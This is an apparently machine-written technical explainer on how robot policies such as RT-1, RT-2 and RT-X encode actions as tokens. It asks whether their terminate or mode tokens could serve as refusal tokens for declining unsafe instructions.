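# Terminate and mode tokens in robot action vocabularies as a basis for refusal tokens

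## How a robot policy writes movements as tokens

A robot policy is a function that takes a robot's sensor readings and returns its next movement. Many recent policies use the same kind of neural network as chatbots. A chatbot produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list that stand for words or pieces of words. Some robot policies produce movement in the same way. Each command to the arm is a short string of tokens, with one position, or slot, for each component of the motion. RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023), two early systems from Google, also have a slot for a symbol that ends the attempt without moving the robot. That symbol, or a new one beside it, might serve as a refusal token, an output whose only meaning is that the policy declines the instruction.

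Interest in a refusal token comes from safety concerns. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that an unsafe movement affects the physical world immediately and may be irreversible, so a content filter cannot correct it afterwards. The danger also often depends on more than the movement. Handing a baby a toy is harmless and handing it a knife is dangerous, but the motor behavior can be the same, as Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *HazardArena*. A limit on speed or force would allow both, so the system needs some way to refuse the instruction.

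### From an instruction to a movement

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained vision-language models, which take images and a question and answer in text, to answer with robot actions. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "action tokens" more broadly, to include a VLA's written plans, program code and goal images. For refusal tokens, the relevant sense is the narrower one, in which an action token is a discrete symbol that stands for one component of a robot command.

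A policy works in episodes, each of which is one attempt at one instruction. In *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the policy starts with the instruction and a first camera image. It returns a probability distribution over possible actions, the system samples one, and the robot carries it out. The camera then supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats until some condition ends the episode. Afterwards the robot gets a score of 1 if it performed the instruction and 0 if it did not. In this closed-loop control, each action depends on a new image, so the policy can correct for a can that rolls away or a grasp that slips. RT-1 ran the loop three times a second until the policy produced a "terminate" action or reached a time limit.

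Most VLAs learn by behavior cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, and the system stores each image, the instruction and the action that the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions probable. Li and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

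where l is the instruction, o≤ₜ is everything observed up to step t, aₜ is the demonstrated action, π_θ is the probability that the policy assigns to it, and E is the average over the demonstrations. When the action is a string of tokens, this becomes the cross-entropy loss familiar from language models: for each slot, the loss is −log p, with p the probability of the token that the demonstration contains. If the policy gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Nearness earns nothing. A token that stands for a movement half a millimeter off costs as much as one that sends the arm the opposite way, if the policy gave the correct token the same probability in both cases.

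A policy with low loss on its demonstrations may still behave badly on the robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) ties closed-loop success to whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names the mismatch between the two, called covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to trustworthy use of cloned policies. Instructions that a robot should decline are similarly missing from the demonstrations. RT-1's training set contained only successful episodes. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that, for cloned policies in general, each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. Such data contain no example of an instruction followed by inaction.

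### Dividing a movement into bins

A movement is a continuous quantity, such as 20 millimeters forward, while a token comes from a finite list. The usual bridge is to divide the range of each component into 256 equal intervals, called bins, and to write down the number of the bin into which the value falls. For a value a in the range from lo to hi, the bin's index is

k = floor( 256 · (a − lo) / (hi − lo) ), clipped to the range 0–255

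and decoding returns the center of the bin:

â = lo + (k + ½) · (hi − lo) / 256

The example below encodes one seven-part arm command: three displacements and three rotations of the gripper, and how far it is open. The ranges are illustrative.

| Component | Range | Value | Index | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (x) | −50 to 50 mm | 20 mm | 179 | 20.12 mm |
| Sideways (y) | −50 to 50 mm | −10 mm | 102 | −9.96 mm |
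| Up (z) | −50 to 50 mm | −35 mm | 38 | −34.96 mm |
| Roll | −15° to 15° | 0° | 128 | 0.06° |
| Pitch | −15° to 15° | 0° | 128 | 0.06° |
| Yaw | −15° to 15° | 9° | 204 | 8.96° |
| Gripper opening | 0 to 1 | 1 | 255 | 0.998 |

For the forward component, the formula gives 256 × (20 + 50) / 100 = 179.2, which rounds down to 179. The gripper value is at the top of its range, so the formula gives 256, which is clipped to 255. The policy's whole output for this step is the string "179 102 38 128 128 204 255", and the robot's controller receives the decoded values in the last column.

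According to the documentation of PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, which implements the rule, the rounding error is at most half a bin. Here that is about 0.2 mm or 0.06°, which hardly matters for picking up a can. But with an even number of bins over a symmetric range, zero falls on the border between two bins, so a rotation of 0° comes back as 0.06°. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, uses a slightly different rule. The documentation of PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, which reproduces that rule, says that 256 marks along the range have 255 bin centers between them, and the middle center is exactly zero.

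The values of lo and hi are a design choice. *OpenVLA* (2024) sets them at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen the range and make every bin coarser. Values beyond the limits are clipped. Whatever the limits are, each of the 256 indices of a movement slot decodes to some amount of movement along that component.

Bins have an advantage over predicting the number directly because they can represent separate alternatives. Suppose that half the demonstrators went around a cup on the left and half on the right. A policy with bins can give each side a probability of one half, but a policy that predicts a single bell curve will center it between the two, on the cup. When Brohan and colleagues replaced RT-1's bins with a bell curve of this kind, success fell from 97% to 68% on familiar tasks and from 76% to 43% on new instructions. The same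 property makes a refusal token conceivable, because a list of alternatives can include an entry that isn't a movement. A policy that predicts the number directly has no such option, since every number it can output is a movement.

### Choosing a token, and forbidding some

For each slot the network computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

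p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ_w exp(ℓ(w))

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. A token that scores 2.3 higher than another is about ten times as probable. The system then samples a token according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

Language models generate one token at a time, with each choice feeding into the next, and VLAs such as OpenVLA do the same. A policy that has just chosen "179" for forward movement can take that into account when it chooses the sideways movement. This is slower, since seven tokens need seven passes through the model. The final version of RT-1 chooses each token without conditioning on the others. A version that did condition them took 36 milliseconds to compute an action instead of 15, and its success rate on familiar tasks was lower, at 85%.

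With softmax and cross-entropy, each training step directly raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave that token. It also directly lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. If a refusal token is never the correct answer in the demonstrations, the direct effect of the loss is always to lower its score. Adding the token to the vocabulary is therefore useless without training examples in which it is the correct output.

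Designers can also rule tokens out altogether. An output constraint is a rule at decoding time that allows only certain tokens. *XGrammar* (2024), which describes software for forcing language models to produce well-formed output, gives the standard method: set the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its probability zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others as they were. In the notation of *GrammarRL* (2026), slightly simplified, with A the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

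q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{w ∈ A} p(w)

Robot systems have a good reason to limit sampling to an allowed set of tokens, because a controller cannot execute words. RT-2, for instance, samples only valid action tokens when its prompt is a robot task. But suppose the network gives a refusal token a probability of 0.90, bin 128 a probability of 0.06 and bin 179 a probability of 0.04. If the allowed set contains only bins, the probabilities of the two movements are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot moves. The resulting command looks the same as if those had been the original probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking can also give a different distribution over complete outputs than sampling freely and discarding outputs that break the rule. Discarding would at least leave a count of how often the network produced the forbidden token. A refusal token therefore needs a place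 in the allowed set as well as examples in the training data.

### Finishing, declining, holding and failing

When a robot arm is motionless at the end of an episode, the policy may have finished the task, declined the instruction, or failed, for example by missing a drawer handle and jamming the arm against the cabinet. It may also be holding, which means repeatedly sending commands that ask for no change in the arm's position. An operator would want to respond differently in each case, but the standard success rate counts only finished tasks as successes and doesn't distinguish between the other three outcomes. Declining and holding are the easiest to confuse. A hold consists of the same tokens as a pause during an ordinary task, but declining is a response to the instruction and needs an output that carries that meaning.

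Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction in 200 variations of one simulated kitchen and sorted the episodes into four groups: completion of any of the kitchen's ten tasks; an attempt, in which the gripper touched something but completed nothing; motion of 5 cm or more without contact; and non-start. No policy produced a single non-start. Success rates on the intended task can hide much of this activity. One policy, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T, completed the task that the scene was set up for in only 6.5% of episodes, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63%. Sentences describing impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese", still led the two GR00T versions to complete some task in 61% and 73% of episodes. The study used one simulated kitchen layout, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings, but the absence of non-starts across six policies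 is unlikely to be due to chance. The scheme has no category for declining, since these policies have no output for it. A policy that refused by staying still would count as a non-start.

Telling failure from refusal is harder. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) ran eight VLAs on instructions with a false premise, such as a reference to an object that is not there. Completion of the original task fell by at least 17.3 percentage points for every model, and by 56.2 for OpenVLA. To check whether the models were holding back, Hou and colleagues paired each run with a run of the same model from the same starting position under a valid instruction, and looked only at pairs in which the valid run succeeded and the false-premise run failed. The models often still approached the original object, and the two paths stayed similar over the first 20 actions, with an average similarity above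 0.65 for every model (1 means identical). Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", meaning that the policy keeps pursuing the task but fails at it. They argue that observable evidence of refusal requires both proof that the policy can do the task and a coordinated suppression of the behavior that belongs to it.

A policy can also look cautious because it lacks the skill to complete a hazardous action, as Chen and colleagues found with less trained versions of four VLAs. They built pairs of scenes that call for the same motion, one safe and one hazardous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They recorded whether the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, whether it reached a nearly irreversible position, and whether it completed the action. As they trained the VLAs further on safe tasks only, the models succeeded more often in the safe scenes and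 also completed the hazardous actions more often.

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to infer the kind of outcome from the arm's path. A dedicated token would record the outcome in the robot's log, as long as training had tied the token to the right instructions.

### What a policy can output instead of "no"

A chat model can decline in words because its vocabulary contains words, but having the words doesn't ensure that a model will use them to decline. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models that plan for robots in written language, using 6,069 instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or otherwise not executable as given. The right response was to withhold execution by saying that something was unclear or by asking. Without special prompting, the best model did so in 39.0% of cases, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview,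 a model made for robot planning, did so in 16.5%. Prompting raised the Gemini model's rate to as much as 93.6%, so it was largely able to withhold execution but acted by default.

A policy whose vocabulary contains only movements cannot refuse an instruction in words, even if prompted to. It can hold still if its bins allow a command close enough to zero and its training included such commands. It can also end the episode if its action string has a place for that. RT-1 has a mode variable that selects the arm, the base or termination, and RT-2 has a terminate token, although its designers meant that token to signal success. Developers can also add a refusal token and train it from scratch. According to *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), however, recent general-purpose VLAs tend to output action chunks, several future actions at once, as continuous numbers. Their movement output has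 no list of symbols to which developers could add a refusal token, so the refusal signal would have to come from a separate output.

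## RT-1 (2022): one variable that selects arm, base or end of episode

RT-1 controls a robot with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a base that can drive around a kitchen. At every step, the policy uses its mode variable to choose between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode. The other outputs describe movements, and the robot uses them only if they match the selected mode. One value of the mode variable therefore cancels all the movements in the same action, which is part of what a refusal token would have to do.

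### Eleven outputs and one control step

RT-1's action has eleven components: seven for the arm, three for the base and one for the mode. The table below pairs them with their field names in TensorFlow's catalog entry for the public version of the training data.

| Component | Field in the public data | When the robot uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper displacement (x, y, z) | world_vector | Mode is "arm" |
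| Gripper rotation (roll, pitch, yaw) | rotation_delta | Mode is "arm" |
| Gripper opening | gripper_closedness_action | Mode is "arm" |
| Base displacement (x, y) | base_displacement_vector | Mode is "base" |
| Base rotation (yaw) | base_displacement_vertical_rotation | Mode is "base" |
| Mode (arm, base or terminate) | terminate_episode | Always |

At each control step, RT-1 combines a new camera image with the previous five. It runs at three steps per second, so the six images cover the last 1.7 seconds. An image network, adjusted to the instruction, turns each image into 81 tokens, and a second module compresses these to 8. RT-1 stores the tokens of older images, so it only processes the new one. A Transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, then takes the 48 tokens from the six images and returns a probability distribution for each of the eleven slots.

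The network runs in about 15 milliseconds, but Brohan and colleagues found that the camera, the network and the other components together took up to 280 milliseconds. They made the system wait that long after every image so that actions would reach the robot at a steady rate.

Suppose the seven arm tokens move the gripper forward and down, as in the earlier example, and the three base tokens drive the robot forward. In "arm" mode, the gripper moves and the base tokens have no effect. In "base" mode, the robot drives and the arm tokens have no effect. In "terminate" mode, the robot does neither and the episode ends. The network produces all eleven tokens in each case. One drawback is that the robot cannot reach and drive in the same step.

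RT-1 predicts its tokens independently, so it can confidently predict a downward arm movement and the mode "terminate" in the same action, and the mode takes precedence. A policy that refused through the mode token would therefore not have to unlearn the movement that the instruction calls for. It would only have to change one output, and if it did so at the first step, the episode would end before the robot moved.

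Episodes that don't end with "terminate" run to the time limit. Brohan and colleagues report neither that limit nor how many episodes ended each way. A policy that picked up a can and then waited for the time limit could still count as successful. RT-1's 97% success rate on familiar tasks therefore doesn't measure how reliably it recognizes that it has finished.

The end of an episode matters more when RT-1 carries out one part of a longer plan. Brohan and colleagues also ran RT-1 under SayCan, a system in which a language model splits a request such as "Bring me two different sodas" into short instructions. The plans averaged 9.6 steps, and the robot completed 67% of the requests in each of two kitchens. SayCan's plans have their own stop symbol, a final step that reads "done". If a planner of this kind moved to the next step whenever an episode ended, it would treat a refusal as a finished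 step. For example, a robot that had refused to pick up a knife would still try to carry out the next step, bringing the knife to someone.

### How the data and code store the mode

The public data store the mode as three integers, presumably one for each mode, with a 1 marking the mode in use. TensorFlow's catalog does not give their order. The fields in the table hold thirteen numbers in total for eleven outputs, so the software has to convert the three integers into one token before training.

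Google Research's *Robotics Transformer* repository contains the official code and three trained versions of the model. In *Reproducing Robotics Transformer 1*, mrtanke (2026) rebuilt the system from the paper and this code. The rebuilt version divides the ten movement components into bins as usual, but rounds the mode to 0, 1 or 2. The network still has 256 possible outputs in every slot, so 253 values in the mode slot correspond to no mode. mrtanke trained the model only on synthetic data, to check that the parts fit together, so the project provides no evidence about how a robot would behave.

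Brohan and colleagues describe the rule more simply, as 256 equal bins for every variable. Applied literally to a mode that runs from 0 to 2, that rule would put the three modes at bins 0, 128 and 255. This would also leave 253 values that never occur in training, but a stray output would still select an existing mode. Bin 60, for example, would decode to 0.47, which rounds to mode 0. When the tokens are 0, 1 and 2, token 60 has no meaning until a programmer assigns one. A developer who wanted to use a spare value for refusal would need to know which rule the decoder follows.

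mrtanke's version also chooses the eleven tokens one after another, unlike the final RT-1. In a sequential design, the position of the mode in the string makes a difference. If the mode comes first, the policy can take it into account when it chooses the movements. If it comes last, the policy can take the movements into account when it decides whether to stop. RT-1's mode depends only on the images and the instruction, which are also what a decision to refuse should depend on.

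### What the demonstrations teach about stopping

Brohan and colleagues collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. At the start of each episode, the robot drove to its station and gave a human operator an instruction to demonstrate. Software chose the instructions to keep the dataset balanced, and nobody asked the operators to turn any down. The operator stood within sight of the robot and steered the arm with virtual-reality remotes and the base with a joystick.

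Every demonstration in the training set is a success, so "terminate" appears only when the task is complete. The policy learns to associate it with images of finished tasks, such as a can in the gripper above the counter.

"Terminate" is also a rare label. The public data contains 87,212 episodes and 3,786,400 steps, according to the statistics file *fractal_OXE / dataset_statistics.json*, so an average episode has 43.4 steps and lasts about 14 seconds at RT-1's control rate. Neither the paper nor the catalog specifies which steps carry the "terminate" label. It makes up 2.3% of all mode labels (1 / 43.4) if only the last step of each episode carries it, and 6.9% if the last three steps do.

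With one such label per episode, a policy that never terminated would predict the mode correctly 97.7% of the time. Consider a slightly better policy that has learned how common "terminate" is but not when to use it, and so gives it a probability of 0.023 at every step. The outcome depends on how the system picks a token:

- If it takes the most probable value, the policy never terminates and every episode runs to the time limit.
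- If it samples, as RT-1 does, the chance of getting through 43 steps without stopping is 0.977⁴³, or about 0.37. Nearly two thirds of episodes would end too early.

Yet this useless policy's average cross-entropy loss on the mode slot would be only 0.11 per step, compared with 5.5 for guessing evenly among the 256 bins of a movement slot. A low overall loss is therefore weak evidence that a policy stops at the right moment.

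RT-1 clearly learned more than how often the "terminate" label occurs. If its runs last about as long as the demonstrations, a mistaken "terminate" in just 0.1% of steps would cut short 4.2% of episodes, yet RT-1 failed on only 3% of familiar tasks for any reason. Its rate of mistaken stops on those tasks must therefore have been below about 0.07% per step. Behavior cloning can evidently train a policy that rarely produces a rare stop symbol at the wrong time. This is encouraging for a refusal token, since false refusals would make a robot useless in the same way. The success rate gives no such bound on how often the policy fails to stop when it should.

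The first step of every successful demonstration is labeled "arm" or "base", unless the task was already complete. Training on these steps lowers the score of "terminate" for images of an untouched scene. A harmful instruction also arrives with an untouched scene, so RT-1 would most likely start to move when it ought to decline. Brohan and colleagues did not test this. Their held-out instructions, such as "move sponge near apple", combine skills and objects from other training tasks. A simple experiment would be to give the three released models harmful or impossible instructions and count how often they output "terminate" before moving.

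The public data may contain some material for training a refusal. TensorFlow's catalog lists yes-or-no ratings for each episode, named "feasible", "undesirable", "success" and "already_success". If a rater marked an instruction as infeasible, the correct first output would be something other than a movement. However, these ratings describe the recordings and are not part of the policy's output. The catalog does not show how many episodes have each rating, and the RT-1 training set contained only successes.

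### Discrete and continuous outputs

Brohan and colleagues also compared RT-1's bins with a bell curve over continuous values in scenes with distracting objects and new backgrounds. The table gives the full success rates in percent, those of the version that chose its tokens in sequence, and the time the network needs for one action.

| Version | Familiar tasks | New instructions | Distracting objects | New backgrounds | Time |
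|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 | 15 ms |
| Continuous outputs | 68 | 43 | 37 | 35 | 16 ms |
| Tokens in sequence | 85 | 71 | 67 | 65 | 36 ms |

The gap in success rate between binned and continuous actions was widest in the most cluttered scenes, where several objects partly hid the target. RT-1, which uses bins, succeeded in 64% of those trials, and the continuous version succeeded in none.

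The experiment changed the action representation as a whole, so it does not show how much the mode variable contributed. But the case for making the mode discrete is even stronger than the case for making movements discrete. Suppose a policy had to predict the mode as a single number, with 0 for "arm", 1 for "base" and 2 for "terminate". If "arm" and "terminate" were equally likely, the prediction that minimizes squared error would be 1, and the robot would move its base. Modes have no meaningful average, and neither would a refusal and a movement placed on the same scale.

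### A termination command learned from reward

Before RT-1, Google had already built a robot system that learned when to stop. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Each action consisted of a movement, a rotation, commands to open and close the gripper, and a command e that ended the episode. The robots were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error using a reward, so their roughly 580,000 grasp attempts included many failures.

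The policy was a network that estimated the total reward to expect after taking an action. At each step, the system used the network to score 64 candidate actions, sampled more near the best six, and chose the one with the highest estimate. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the robot ended it with an object lifted above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. Each step before the end earned a reward of −0.05, and the system discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

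These numbers determine when stopping is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the grasp counts as a success if the robot stops now, and p′ the chance if it takes one more step first. The two values are

stop now: p
one more step, then stop: −0.05 + 0.9 · p′

When the chance of success p is 0.80, another step is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 0.94. The termination command therefore marks the grasp as good enough.

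Kalashnikov and colleagues compared the learned command with a hand-written rule that ended the episode once the closed gripper had passed a height of 0.13 and was still moving up. With training on stored data alone, the success rate was 87% with the learned command and 81% with the rule. After further practice on the robots, the rates were 96% and 95%. If these comparisons used 714 grasps, as the main test did, the six-point difference is about 43 grasps and unlikely to be chance, while the one-point difference is about seven grasps and could easily be chance. In simulation, the learned command had a lower success rate early in training (67% against 75%) but nearly the same rate by the end (94% against 95%). Learning when to stop therefore reduced performance little or not at all, and it removed the need to write a new stopping rule for every task.

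In principle, the same reward could have taught the robots to give up. When the gripper is empty, stopping gives a reward of 0, while another step gives −0.05 and is worth taking only if the probability that it leads to a success is above about 0.06. When a grasp is hopeless, the best action is therefore to stop immediately. But the network could only output values between 0 and 1, so it could not represent the negative value of carrying on. It would give both a hopeless attempt and an immediate stop a value of roughly 0. Kalashnikov and colleagues report no cases of a robot giving up, but they describe several failed attempts in a row on a small lock stuck in a corner of the bin.

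QT-Opt's training also included stops at the wrong time. While collecting data, the robots took a random action in 20% of steps, and 8% of those actions were the termination command. A robot that stopped before lifting anything got no reward, so the network received direct evidence about when not to stop. RT-1's demonstrations contain no such mistakes. When Brohan and colleagues added QT-Opt data to RT-1's training set, they used only the 209,000 successful episodes and labeled them all with the instruction "pick anything". This raised RT-1's success at picking objects from a bin from 22% to 39%, but it added no examples in which stopping was the wrong choice.

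## RT-2 and RT-X (2023): termination as part of the action string

RT-2 learned from the same kitchen demonstrations as RT-1, but it writes each action as a line of text divided into slots. The first slot holds the command to continue or end the episode. The model fills the slots one at a time from a vocabulary that also contains ordinary words. In principle, such a model could decline an instruction with a special value in the first slot or in words. However, RT-2's decoding rule blocks the words, and its training data never pair the stop command with an instruction the robot should decline.

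### Eight fields in a line of text

Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X (5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion). At each control step, the model receives a camera image and a question asking which action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The answer has eight fields: terminate, three displacements of the gripper, three rotations, and how far the gripper extends. RT-2 drops RT-1's outputs for driving the base, so the first field only has to distinguish between continuing and ending the episode.

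The paper's sample string, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers. Brohan and colleagues left it unchanged in the proceedings of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) repeats it when describing RT-X, a project that trained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from many robots. Chebotar and Yu (2023) give the complete string, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in *RT-2: New model translates vision and language into action*, their announcement on Google DeepMind's website. The missing number was therefore the last one, for the gripper, and the 1 at the start belongs to the terminate field.

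The table below decodes the complete string, using the earlier illustrative ranges for a seven-part arm command. The last column shows what the token "1" would mean in each slot.

| Slot | Token in the sample | Decoded value | Meaning of "1" in this slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | 1 | continue | continue |
| Forward (x) | 128 | 0.20 mm | −49.41 mm |
| Sideways (y) | 91 | −14.26 mm | −49.41 mm |
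| Up (z) | 241 | 44.34 mm | −49.41 mm |
| Roll | 5 | −14.36° | −14.82° |
| Pitch | 101 | −3.11° | −14.82° |
| Yaw | 127 | −0.06° | −14.82° |
| Gripper extension | 217 | 0.85 | 0.006 |

If the software read the string one position off, "continue" would become almost the largest possible backward movement. The model can use one token for all these meanings because it predicts each token from everything already in the string, so a "1" directly after the question is a separate prediction from a "1" after three other numbers. A refusal value could therefore be an ordinary number. A "2" could mean "I decline" in the first slot and still stand for a movement in the other seven.

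Brohan and colleagues don't specify which value ends the episode. All the complete strings they print begin with 1, including those for robots that have just received an instruction and then carry it out. The 1 therefore almost certainly means "continue", even though the field is called "terminate". This value may be left over from RT-1's three-way mode variable, if "arm" was mode 1.

### Two vocabularies

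A language model's vocabulary is fixed before robot training begins, so Brohan and colleagues had to find 256 existing tokens to stand for the bins. PaLI-X already has a separate token for every integer up to 1000, so they used the token "128" for bin 128, and so on. PaLM-E has no such number tokens, so they overwrote the 256 tokens that occur least often in text and trained the model to use them as bins.

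In the PaLI-X version, the token "5" can still be the answer to a question about how many cans are on the table. In the PaLM-E version, the overwritten tokens lose their old meanings, which does little harm because they were rare. The difference had no obvious effect on the robot's performance. Success on familiar tasks was 91% for the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X version and 93% for PaLM-E, and both averaged 62% with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so these results don't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, but they do show that a model can learn to control a robot with symbols that previously had nothing to do with movement.

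The PaLI-X and PaLM-E vocabularies both have room for a refusal token. PaLI-X has more than 700 integer tokens that don't represent action bins, so a developer could reserve one, such as "999". In PaLM-E, a developer could overwrite an additional rarely used token. Neither change would add parameters to the network. However, the new token would initially have no association with refusal, unlike a word such as "no", which has one from pretraining.

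### The decision to stop comes first

Brohan and colleagues intended the policy's terminate command to signal successful completion. If RT-2 ended an episode at the first step because the instruction was harmful, it would formally be signaling success. According to Chebotar and Yu, the robot does not execute the commands that follow "terminate" in the string, so the terminate command cancels the accompanying movements, as in RT-1.

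What is new in RT-2 is the order of the decisions. For a string of tokens a₁ to a₈, with camera image o and instruction l, the model's probability is

p(a₁, …, a₈ | o, l) = p(a₁ | o, l) · p(a₂ | a₁, o, l) · … · p(a₈ | a₁, …, a₇, o, l)

The model generates the token for continuing or stopping before it generates any movement tokens. If this first token is "terminate", the software can skip the other seven.

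The position of the stop field can also change the outcome. Suppose a policy gives refusal a probability of 0.4 and each of three forward movements a probability of 0.2, and the system always takes the most probable token.

- With the stop field first, the choice is between stopping at 0.4 and continuing at 0.6, so the robot moves.
- With the stop field last, the refusal examples in training need something in the seven movement slots, for instance bin 128 throughout. The first choice is then between bin 128 at 0.4 and three forward bins at 0.2 each. The system picks 128, completes the rest of the refusal string and stops.

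If the system sampled its tokens instead, a policy that had learned these probabilities exactly would refuse 40% of the time in either order. The first position has the advantage of comparing refusal with all possible movements combined, so the result doesn't depend on how many ways there are to do the task. It also provides one probability that software can check before the robot has a movement to carry out. A cautious operator could require a stop whenever that probability exceeds 0.2.

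RT-2 can decide to stop only once per control step. The largest model runs on a cloud service and produces one to three actions per second, while the 5-billion-parameter version produces about five. The delay is harmless at the start of an episode, because the robot is not yet moving, but if a hazard appears halfway through a movement, the largest model may need up to a second to react.

The stop command is an even rarer label in RT-2's training than in RT-1's because web data fills part of each batch. Brohan and colleagues trained the largest model on batches of 2,048 examples, about half of them from robots. If one robot step in 43.4 ends an episode, as in the public RT-1 data, then "terminate" is the correct label for about 24 examples per batch, or 1.2%.

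### Why a refusal in words cannot come out

RT-2's vocabulary still contains all the words needed for a refusal, but the system samples only valid action tokens whenever the prompt asks for a robot action. On other tasks, such as describing a picture, the model can use its full vocabulary. The same network could therefore answer "no" when asked whether a baby should have a knife, and then produce a movement when a user tells the robot to give the baby the knife.

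Suppose that after the instruction about the knife, the network gives the word "no" a probability of 0.900, "continue" 0.099 and "terminate" 0.001. The output constraint excludes "no" and rescales "continue" to 0.99 and "terminate" to 0.01, so the robot almost certainly moves. "Terminate" is very unlikely in a scene that the robot has not yet touched, so nearly all of the probability removed from "no" goes to "continue".

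That example may overstate the probability of "no", because training also makes words less likely. O'Neill and colleagues explain that RT-2's training loss covers all possible language tokens. The correct token in the robot examples is always an action token, so each example lowers the scores of words after a robot prompt. The probability of "no" may therefore be close to zero even before the output constraint applies. Brohan and colleagues did not measure it, but anyone with access to the model could do so by giving it harmful instructions and recording the scores of words before the constraint removes them.

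Brohan and colleagues also don't specify whether the set of allowed tokens is the same in every slot. If all 256 action tokens are allowed everywhere, a spare value such as "2" can already appear in the first slot, and a developer would only have to train the model to output it and program the robot's software to interpret it. If the first slot allows only "continue" and "terminate", or if the refusal token is a new one such as "999", the developer would also have to add it to the allowed tokens.

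One variant of RT-2 does produce words in response to a robot instruction. Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples that put a short plan before the action. For the instruction "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the eight numbers follow. In an example from Chebotar and Yu's announcement, a user needed to hammer a nail and asked which object might help. The model answered "Rocks" and then gave an action. In this variant, the constraint can apply only to the output after the plan.

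The model could write a refusal in the plan, but the words alone would not stop the robot. In the training format an action follows every plan, and all the printed actions begin with 1. A model that wrote "do not hand over the knife" might still continue with a movement, unless further training had linked such plans to stopping. The order of the string would help with that training, because the model writes the plan before it chooses the first action token and can take the plan into account when deciding whether to stop. Brohan and colleagues evaluated this variant only through examples and reported no success rates for it.

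### Termination in RT-X

O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. They then trained RT-1-X and RT-2-X, new versions of the two Google models, on data from nine types of robot arm. Both models keep eight action dimensions, one for ending the episode and seven for moving the gripper.

O'Neill and colleagues describe all eight dimensions as divided into 256 uniform bins, whereas Brohan and colleagues had exempted the termination command. Taken literally, the newer description would encode a yes-or-no flag as 0 or 255, but the sample string begins with 1. The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration's public project page describes a seven-dimensional action, and the notes that Google DeepMind (2023) released with RT-1-X list seven variables for the gripper and no termination, so a developer who relied on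 these two pages would not know that the model has a stop output.

Yet in RT-X, "end the episode" means the same on every robot, while the meaning of a movement token varies. O'Neill and colleagues scale each dataset's actions separately, and they let a value stand for a position, a change in position or a speed, depending on the robot. The same movement tokens can therefore produce very different motions on two robots. Even holding still has no common code, because a string of zeros keeps the arm where it is if the values are changes in position, but sends it to a particular place if they are absolute positions. A refusal value in the termination slot could, like "end the episode", mean the same on every robot.

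The pooled datasets record termination in different ways. The table shows the formats of six datasets, four from the training mixture for the RT-X models and two others from the wider collection.

| Dataset | In the RT-X training mixture | How the action records termination |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Yes | Three integers |
| Jaco Play | Yes | Three integers |
| Berkeley UR5 | Yes | One number |
| Bridge | Yes | One number in an older catalog entry, no field in a newer one |
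| UCSD Kitchen | No | Last of eight numbers |
| Stanford HYDRA | No | No field |

TensorFlow's entry for Jaco Play has the same three-integer termination field as the RT-1 data, although its listed actions include no base movement. For Berkeley UR5, the termination field is a single decimal number. The dataset's own page, *berkeley ur5*, lists "terminate" as the last of eight values in the expert's input, so the software has to move it to the front to match RT-2's string. TensorFlow's *ucsd kitchen dataset converted externally to rlds* also lists an eight-number action that includes termination, while its *stanford hydra dataset converted externally to rlds* lists only the seven movement values.

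Bridge is a large set of demonstrations in toy kitchens. An older version of its TensorFlow entry includes a termination number, but a newer version has a seven-number action without one, even though the dataset's version number and episode counts are the same. Anyone who trains a policy from the newer format gets no stop command unless they construct it themselves.

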